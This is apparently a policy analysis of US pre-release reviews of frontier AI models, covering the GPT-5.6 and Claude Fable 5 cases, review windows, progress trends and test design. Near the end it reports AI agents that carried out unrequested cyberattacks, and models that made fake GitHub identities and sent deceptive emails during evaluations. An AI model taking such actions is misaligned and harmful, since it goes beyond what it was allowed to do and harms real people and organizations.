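Outsiders can no longer check this. On June 30 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources*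 (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, CAISI's entire $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year to run basic evaluations of new models and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI strategy. The president requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

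These figures make a backlog plausible but don't show that one exists. In late June and early July, CAISI was testing both Anthropic's repaired safeguards and GPT-5.6, and neither company said it had to wait for the other's review to end. If a few more developers had models ready in the same month, some could have to wait.

### GPT-5.6, June 3 to July 9

GPT-5.6 is a family of three closed models, the strongest of which is Sol. Private testers got access on June 3, the day after President Trump signed the order on frontier models. OpenAI also showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch.

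On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. By June 25 Altman had told employees of the plan in a memo and hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks later.

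The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. OpenAI sent officials a list of names and received feedback. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, company executives said they couldn't share how the White House was approving customers. CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. On July 7, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed, and the company announced the launch that night. The general release came on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

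The added delay was 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26. Two sources give that assumption some support. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described the launch as postponed, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the limited start to the government's request. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before launch, until about July 10.

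On the public evidence, the request delayed general release by between zero and 13 days, assuming that OpenAI had not planned a general launch before June 26. The delay was zero if OpenAI would have finished that testing before a general release anyway, and 13 days if it would have launched on June 26 and tested while the public used the model, as it continued to do after July 9. OpenAI might even have run the two weeks of testing to use the time that the request created.

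Starting the government review earlier might have shortened the delay. If a 30-day review had begun on June 3, alongside the private testers, it would have finished on July 3. That would have meant a delay of seven days instead of 13 if the launch was planned for June 26, and no delay if it was planned for July 9. This assumes the June 3 version was the final candidate, which is optimistic because OpenAI was still improving the safeguards.

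GPT-5.6 is weak evidence about the order, because the framework the order called for did not exist yet. Officials also went beyond the order's text. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That describes the order accurately, but OpenAI accepted more than notice and testing when it submitted its customer list for comment and launched two days after a reported green light. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has called the situation since Anthropic's Mythos model an "informal" licensing regime. The case can show the burden that a hurried, improvised review placed on one cooperative company with a closed model. The partial launch reduced that burden, because OpenAI could serve some customers and learn from them in the meantime. A developer that planned to publish weights could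 do the same only by first offering its model as a closed one.

### Claude Fable 5, June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, after the weeks of testing described above. That day it also gave a small number of organizations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. CAISI appears to have tested the model within days of the launch, and Transformer found little sign that CAISI's results influenced what happened next.

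On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, the US laws that restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

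The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no abilities unique to that model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. If so, the government withdrew a model over abilities that other models already had, and the marginal risk was small.

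Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick sent a letter allowing Mythos 5 to go back to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users on July 1.

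The government restricted the model after it was on sale, using a legal power separate from any notification rule. Officials already knew about the model and had helped to test its safeguards, and Anthropic had launched it without waiting for permission. The launch date never moved, so the delay formula doesn't apply, and the 18 days were not a delay caused by pre-release testing.

The case gives a rough figure for one term in the formula, the time to fix what a review finds. Anthropic and the government took at most 18 days to examine the bypass, then build and test a repair. That includes time spent negotiating terms, in intensive talks between senior executives and officials. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists what the company agreed to in exchange, including reporting malicious activity to the government. For the company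 with 35 days of work left, a 30-day review followed by an 18-day repair would delay the release by 13 days.

Fable 5 also shows that a completed test doesn't protect a developer from later intervention. That might make companies more willing to accept a formal review if it came with some assurance. Anthropic later promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, read this as an attempt to avoid a repeat.

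### Reviews that left no visible delay

Most government testing does not seem to have affected launch dates. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists CAISI tests of the model's biological and cyber abilities and UK AISI tests of its cyber abilities. Fable 5 also launched after government testing. If Axios is right that the GPT-5.6 request in June was the first of its kind, none of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations up to May had led officials to ask an American company for a restricted launch. Those evaluations may still have led to schedule changes that neither side announced.

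Releases since July provide less evidence about delays. In August OpenAI released updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, and there is no publicly known request to hold them back. But the company gave the updates the same risk rating as the July versions and reused the same safeguards, so officials had less to examine than with a new model. The administration had still not published its review framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without a public list of reviewed models, an on-time launch could mean that a review was quick, that it ran in parallel with the company's own work, or that there was no review.

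### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days

The administration argued over the length of the window before it signed the order. According to the lobbying firm BGR, a draft that President Trump was due to sign on May 21 allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The order he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

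Applied to the two companies from the earlier examples, the three windows would add very different delays:

| Review window | 21 days of company work left | 35 days of company work left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, nothing to fix | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days, then a 10-day repair | 3 | 0 |
| 30 days, nothing to fix | 9 | 0 |
| 30 days, then a 10-day repair | 19 | 5 |
| 90 days, nothing to fix | 69 | 55 |
| 90 days, then a 10-day repair | 79 | 65 |

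The case for a short window is that delay hurts developers competitively and keeps the model from people who would use it. American developers compete with each other and with increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models, so they can lose customers in even a few weeks. OpenAI argued that limited access also keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, which would work against the order's goal of strengthening cybersecurity. UK AISI's experience also supports a short window, since testers who break a safeguard within hours don't need three months to find the first problem.

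Supporters of a longer window have said much less publicly about why they wanted 90 days. The best argument for more time is that developers need time to fix the faults testers find. An 18-day repair like Anthropic's could not fit inside a 14-day window, but it could fit inside a 30-day one if officials reported the fault by day 12. A small staff that has to test several models at once, partly in classified facilities, also needs extra time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent research centers as assessors and acknowledges that this would take longer, but considers the delay manageable.

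None of this comes close to justifying a 90-day window for the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic have described. That window would last many weeks longer than either company's outside testing, and it would delay almost any developer that didn't hand over its model long before the final version was ready. Thirty days is easier to defend because it roughly matches the time careful developers already take.

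Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "minor win" for the technology industry. He considered the signed order otherwise practically unchanged. The government still decides which models count as covered, and companies still fear that a voluntary review will become mandatory.

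## Whether later releases mean slower development

A rule that delays every launch by the same number of days makes the public wait longer for each model, but models can still improve as much each year as before. Development slows only if the delay interferes with work on later models.

### A fixed delay and a lower rate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, as Globaia explains. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

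If a rule delays every release by 30 days, the best public model on any given date is the one people would otherwise have had a month earlier. The public frontier is then 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points, below where it would have been without the rule, and the gap is still 1.2 points five years later. With a 90-day delay, the gap would be 3.5 points. Both gaps are small on this scale, where Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

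If a rule cut the rate of progress by a tenth, from 14 points a year to 12.6, the gap would be 1.4 points after one year and 7 points after five. Even a cut this small soon sets progress back more than a fixed one-month delay would.

Early data can make a fixed delay look like slower development. In the first three months after a 30-day delay begins, the public sees only about two months' worth of progress, so growth appears to have fallen by a third. Over two years, the shortfall is about 4 percent. A lengthening delay also reduces measured growth. If a backlog stretched the delay from 30 days to 60 over a year, the public frontier would rise by about 12.8 points that year instead of 14, even if development continued at the same pace.

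A constant delay can still do harm. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that a 30-day window could hurt companies whose business depends on adopting new models early. That harm would come from waiting for models that already exist, not from slower development.

### How a delay could affect the next model

Launching later delays revenue, which could leave less money for research. If every company waits 30 days, each can keep selling its older model, then sell the new one for as long as it would have without the wait. A company that waits alone loses more. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months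 apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei was describing Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, not the pace of AI development across the industry. When a customer leaves Anthropic for a rival, the rival has more to spend on research. Total investment falls only if customers buy less AI altogether, or if investors expect the whole industry to earn less. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the newsletter post Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do serious damage.

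Developers also learn from users, who find faults and uses that testers miss. A month's delay could matter because new models now come out so quickly. OpenAI's main GPT releases between December 2025 and July 2026 came four to eleven weeks apart, so feedback delayed by a month may come too late for the next model and help only the one after it. A limited preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, preserves some of this feedback. There is no good estimate of how much the rest of the feedback matters.

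Testing also takes staff away from other work. Notice alone takes very little staff time. The Biden-era reporting proposal would have taken about eight weeks of one person's time a year at each company. Anthropic has moved far more people without any rule requiring it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work, which is a few percent at most for a company that has hired thousands of people.

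If each release brings a fixed amount of work with officials, developers may release less often and put more into each model. In Epoch AI's data, a new top score appeared about every 53 days between September 2024 and June 2026. With evenly spaced releases, the best public model would be about 26 days old on average. Doubling the interval would double that age and leave the public about one point further behind in score. Progress inside the companies could continue at the same pace, although outsiders would see less of it.

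### A developer's use of its own model

A release rule would slow research most directly if it kept a developer from using its new model. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

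The damage depends on how much better the new model is than the one before it, since researchers can keep using the older one. Suppose a company normally takes 90 days to get from one model to the next. Then:

> days to the next model = 90 + (share of research speed lost without the new model × days of waiting)

If research goes half as fast without the new model, a 30-day wait sets the company back 15 days, and the next model takes 105 days instead of 90. If every model still improves by the same amount, progress falls from 14 points a year to 12. After two years, the company is four points behind where it would have been, and the gap keeps growing. If the new model is only a small upgrade and research is a fifth slower without it, progress falls to about 13.1 points a year.

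The US review framework may limit a company's internal use of its model while officials examine it. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that this "seems to suggest" that staff could not use the model freely.

The order behind the framework suggests that the limit may apply only to government staff. It gives agencies access subject to confidentiality, "insider-risk" and intellectual-property protections, in a passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Those conditions protect the developer against leaks by the people reviewing its model. This narrower reading seems more likely, because locking developers out of their own models would be a far heavier demand than anything in the order.

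Even if "employees" does mean the developer's staff, the effect on development depends on details in the unpublished text. The limit could be a complete ban, a cap on the number of users, or a ban on certain uses, such as building the next model. It could apply to every copy or only to the government's, in which case research would continue as usual. It is also unclear whether the limit covers earlier versions of the same model, which may be nearly as useful, or whether engineers may fix faults that reviewers find.

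Two features would reduce the effect of even a strict limit. Officials wanted models as close to launch as possible, so researchers might have used a model for weeks before submitting it. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that found the limit too burdensome could decline the review.

### The trend before and after mid-2026

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that held the top score at release. Its current line uses 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Top scores for non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis instead split the scores at April 2024 and found that progress nearly doubled after that, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

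Both analyses link the acceleration to reasoning models. The acceleration happened while Biden's reporting order was in effect, so the order did not prevent it. But that is poor evidence that reporting is harmless, because hardly any model of the time reached the order's threshold.

The table compares the best public score with Epoch AI's line, which is a projection after June 9, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Best score so far | Trend line | Difference |
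|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| June 9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| August 13 | 162.5 (still Claude Fable 5) | 164.5 | −2.0 |
| November 9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | about 168 | about +6 |

The summer's 65-day gap without a new record was not unusual, though it looks like a slowdown that began just after President Trump signed the June order. Two earlier gaps, in late 2024 and early 2025, lasted 96 and 104 days. The only launch that officials are known to have held back during the summer, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, can't explain the gap. The model scored 161.1, so it would not have set a record even if OpenAI had released it to everyone on June 26.

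The government's suspension of Fable 5 had a clearer effect, though it was small and temporary. While the model was switched off in June, the best available model was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 0.8 points lower. The index does not show this drop because it tracks when models are released, not whether they stay available.

Progress then picked up. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score by late October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. They considered the jump notable but called the score "just one data point". Fable 5.2 scored six points above the trend line, which equals about five months of progress at the usual pace. Its score is at or slightly above the top of the 90 percent range for a new record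 at that date, about 164.4 to 173.9. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Despite their scores, neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when given real tasks from the organization's work.

This is good evidence against a large slowdown in public releases. If the rate had halved in June, the top score would have been about 165 by November. But progress might have been even faster without the rules, so the evidence doesn't show that they had no effect.

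### Why the trend can't isolate the effect of rules

The US review framework is voluntary and only about four months old. There is no public list of reviewed models, so outsiders can't compare them with unreviewed ones. The leading American companies also compete with each other, so a rule that slowed one could change what the others release and when.

Revisions to a model's score can be larger than the effect of a 30-day delay. Astra's score was 166 when Lee first described its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November it was 169, a change more than twice the effect of such a delay. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, and that autumn it also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. A rule that cut progress by a tenth would take more than two years to push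 the frontier out of the range Epoch AI gives for November, even if that range grew no wider.

Companies also slow down by choice. Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. According to Lotz, no security incident prompted the delay. Pretraining has moved from November to January, so any effect on public scores will come later and could easily be mistaken for the result of a law that took effect in the meantime.

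Changes in computing power could hide a slowdown caused by later releases or be mistaken for one. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4.6-fold increase in a year in capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. A developer with many more agents working on research could lose time to a review and still speed up. The record for AI is also much shorter than those available to studies of medical-device approval, so arguments about how a rule could affect research are more useful than the trend so far.

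### Rules meant to slow development

Some proposals would slow progress on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. A 30-day delay to each launch would not provide nearly that much time.

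In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic has begun its own experimental 14-day wait, which applies after it trains any model that advances the frontier and covers research into making future models more capable. That wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

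This works the opposite way from a release review. Officials can review a model while its developer uses it for research, which delays the launch but not the next model. During Amodei's wait, the developer can prepare the launch and sell the model to customers, but it can't use the model to develop a successor. The same arithmetic as before gives the effect on progress, starting from 14 points a year and 90 days between models:

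| Length of wait | A fifth of research speed lost | Half of research speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13.6 points a year | 13.0 |
| 30 days | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| 60 days | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| 90 days | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The table assumes that every new model triggers the wait. A law that applied only to much stronger models would trigger it less often, but each wait would probably slow progress more, because the older model would be a poorer substitute. In the table's bottom-right cell, progress falls by a third, which is far more than notice or testing rules could plausibly cause if they don't restrict internal use.

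Amodei opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. They disagree about how long alignment will take and whether China would cooperate. But both want to restrict development itself, which a rule requiring notice and testing before release does not do.

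### Whether testing could speed adoption

Testing might also help AI spread faster. Hospitals, banks and other cautious customers may adopt a model sooner if someone independent has checked it, and their spending could then pay for more research. TechTarget expects that taking part in voluntary reviews could become a factor when businesses choose a supplier, but there is little evidence yet that reviews have raised sales. People have adopted AI quickly without them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily use had more than doubled. Lack of trust may still hold back the most cautious buyers.

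The argument about accidents is stronger. If testers had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards before launch, Anthropic could have fixed it without taking the model away from customers. But government testers had already spent weeks on the model without finding it, so even extensive testing can miss a serious fault.

A serious accident can also lead to much heavier restrictions. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

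Testing can itself cause accidents. Nolan also reported that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring to catch such behavior earlier.

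## What changes when no tests are prescribed

A rule can require a developer to test a model without specifying which tests to run or what results are acceptable. The developer then has to guess what will satisfy officials. A cautious company might delay its launch for weeks, even though the rule doesn't require it, while a company in a hurry might run only a few quick tests.

### Three kinds of safety rule

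*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a company's work that they control. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or steps a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to study its risks and plan how to control them, and usually to follow the plan. For an AI model, a technology-based rule might require a particular filter, a performance-based rule might limit how many attacks get past the filter, and a management-based rule might require a plan for finding and fixing the filter's weaknesses.

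A rule that prescribes a test with a pass mark is performance-based, while one that requires companies to test but lets them choose the methods is management-based. Most of the obligations in California's law and the EU's code are management-based.

The best kind of rule depends on what the government can easily find out. Performance-based rules suit problems where officials can measure the result. Technology-based rules suit industries whose companies work in much the same way and change slowly. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, because companies know their own operations better than officials do. Food is one of their main examples. Inspectors can't see bacteria, laboratory results can arrive after the meat has shipped, and plants make products as different as milk and pizza. In the late 1990s, US regulators therefore began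 requiring meat, poultry and seafood plants to work out where contamination could occur, set their own limits at those points and keep records.

Frontier AI has similar problems. The disasters the rules aim to prevent are too rare to count, and developers change their methods from one model to the next.

### The case for leaving the tests open

Prescribed tests would soon be out of date. After President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose a permanent reporting rule. At the recent pace of a new top score every 53 days on Epoch AI's index, about six models would have taken the lead in that time. A test written for one model may be too easy for the next, or miss an ability that nobody expected.

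Developers also know things about their models that officials don't, such as what the training data contained and where earlier versions failed. When no tests are prescribed, they can use this knowledge to focus their testing. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find their own company's rules reasonable, and so to follow them.

Companies also have an incentive to prepare for a fixed test. If a rule specified 500 hacking questions, a developer could pass by training its model to refuse those questions and close variants, without making the model much safer. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because published tests tend to end up in training data.

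### The case against

When no tests are prescribed, nobody can say how much testing is enough. Massachusetts imposes a similarly vague duty when it requires companies to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors may be unable to enforce such duties consistently, and that some may use the vagueness to favor a company. An official who dislikes a company could also use it to find fault with almost any test.

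Many food plants did too little. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture closely examined 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Those 47 plants were less than 1 percent of the total and may not have been typical.

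The rules may have helped anyway. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons don't rule out other causes. The department had also set its own limits on Salmonella, so the meat figures come from a period when an open duty and a prescribed test applied together.

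A badly designed duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company with a 10 percent chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the search reveals a problem the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the company loses $100,000 on average, before counting the cost of the search, and is better off not looking. A developer faces a similar choice when a deeper search for dangerous abilities could delay its launch. The rule therefore has to require the search itself, and officials have to be able to tell a serious search from a superficial one.

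Whether companies test too much or too little depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a longer study would delay a launch by 25 days and cost the company $1 million a day, or $25 million in total. Avoiding California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't justify that delay on its own. An EU fine of 3 percent on a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million. If the longer study cut the chance of that fine by five percentage points, it would be worth $30 million to the company, which is more than the $25 million cost. Vague duties are therefore likely to make companies test too little where fines are small and too much where they are large, although companies also care about their reputations and about safety itself.

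### Two companies with the same model

Suppose Company A and Company B finish identical models, and a rule requires only that they test for dangerous hacking abilities and report the results. Over two weeks, Company A makes 300 automated attempts to get the model's help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. Company B makes the same attempts, then pays security specialists to attack the model's safeguards for the rest of a two-month study. In the fifth week a specialist finds a jailbreak, and Company B fixes it.

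Company A reports no failures, and Company B reports a serious one. A regulator comparing the two reports might well think Company A's model is safer, even though it has a flaw that Company B has fixed in its own.

If Company A's 300 failed attempts were independent, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1 percent of the time. It learns very little about a skilled attacker who tries something else. Company B's report shows that the company found and repaired one hole, but not how many others remain. The regulator also can't tell whether the reports differ because of the models or because of the tests, since in practice it wouldn't know that the models were identical. It can't easily fault Company A either, because the company did what the rule required.

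A clean result is more reassuring after a longer search. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a flaw like this one, with the same chance of success each day. Then:

> chance of finding the flaw within t days = 1 − e^(−t/30)

The table applies this formula to three lengths of testing. It assumes that all the tests are equally good per day, which favors Company A. It also assumes that the regulator initially put the chance that the model had such a flaw at 50%, and that the company had 35 days of other launch work to do while testing continued.

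| Length of testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 39% | 0 days |
| 30 days | 63% | 27% | 0 days |
| 60 days | 86% | 12% | 25 days |

Real regulators don't have these numbers. They could approximate them by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many each company's testers find. They could also run the same small set of tests on every model themselves, which would allow some comparison even if companies chose all the other tests.

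### What a safe harbor would change

A safe harbor is a published set of steps that officials promise to accept as sufficient. A company can do something else, but it has to show that its approach is adequate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to offering one for seafood. Coglianese and Lazer quote its guidance, which describes measures that would "likely" produce an acceptable plan. Under that guidance, processors that use other measures have to establish scientifically that those measures work. The EU's code has a similar role for AI, but it lets the company choose its tests, so a developer that signs it still doesn't know exactly how much testing is enough.

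If the regulator published a 30-day safe harbor that combined automated tests with attacks by outside specialists, Company B could stop testing after 30 days and launch 25 days earlier. Company A would probably extend its testing from 14 days to 30, because it would gain legal protection without delaying its launch. The chance of finding the flaw would rise from 37 to 63 percent at Company A and fall from 86 to 63 percent at Company B. The average would barely change, but the delay would disappear and the regulator could compare the results.

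This outcome depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. If both companies had planned two-month studies, the safe harbor would make both models less safe. The safe harbor could also go out of date, and companies could train their models to satisfy it, as they could with a prescribed test. An expiry date would help, as would requiring companies to test any new ability the listed steps didn't cover.

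Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies may come to treat voluntary guidance as compulsory. That could harm an open-weight developer if the listed steps were written as if every company controlled its model after release.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

Under the US framework of August 2026, the government chooses the tests, but most developers can't find out what the tests are or which models should take them. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three open questions in late July: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

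Finishing the framework did not settle these questions for outsiders. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 3 the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, officials briefed selected companies on the framework. Someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it left "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" without clear definitions, so even the companies that attended may not know which of their models qualify. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

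More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish its AI framework, as first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Americans for Responsible Innovation had said in August, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarized the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies and leaves everyone else to work without seeing the framework.

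The complaint about big companies is strongest for a small developer planning a closed frontier model, which can't design its testing or choose a launch date with confidence while its larger rivals can. Open-weight developers may need the details less if the framework really excludes their models, but they can't confirm that without the text. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview, though Meta and Nvidia, which have both published weights, were present. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that open-source models came up in the discussions.

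### The government's reasons for secrecy

The government gave its legal reasons after Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. Its court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the review.

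On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It also relied on an exemption covering presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

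The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, companies could train for them, and foreign governments could learn which abilities US agencies fear most. Those reasons apply much less to the terms of the review, which the government could publish without revealing the tests. The terms include how long the review lasts, who conducts it, how a company can dispute a result and whether its staff can keep using the model.

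The June order allowed for this distinction. It classifies the benchmarking process but, as Axios noted, doesn't require officials to publish the framework, so they could choose whether to do so. The claim about internal deliberations also looks weak, because the document was finished and officials had already discussed it with companies.

### California's approach

California also lets developers choose their tests, but anyone can read its law, the large companies' safety frameworks and the reports they publish with each model. A small developer can use what its rivals did as a rough guide to how much testing is enough.

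California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study of the state's law by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The study concludes that the state also needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

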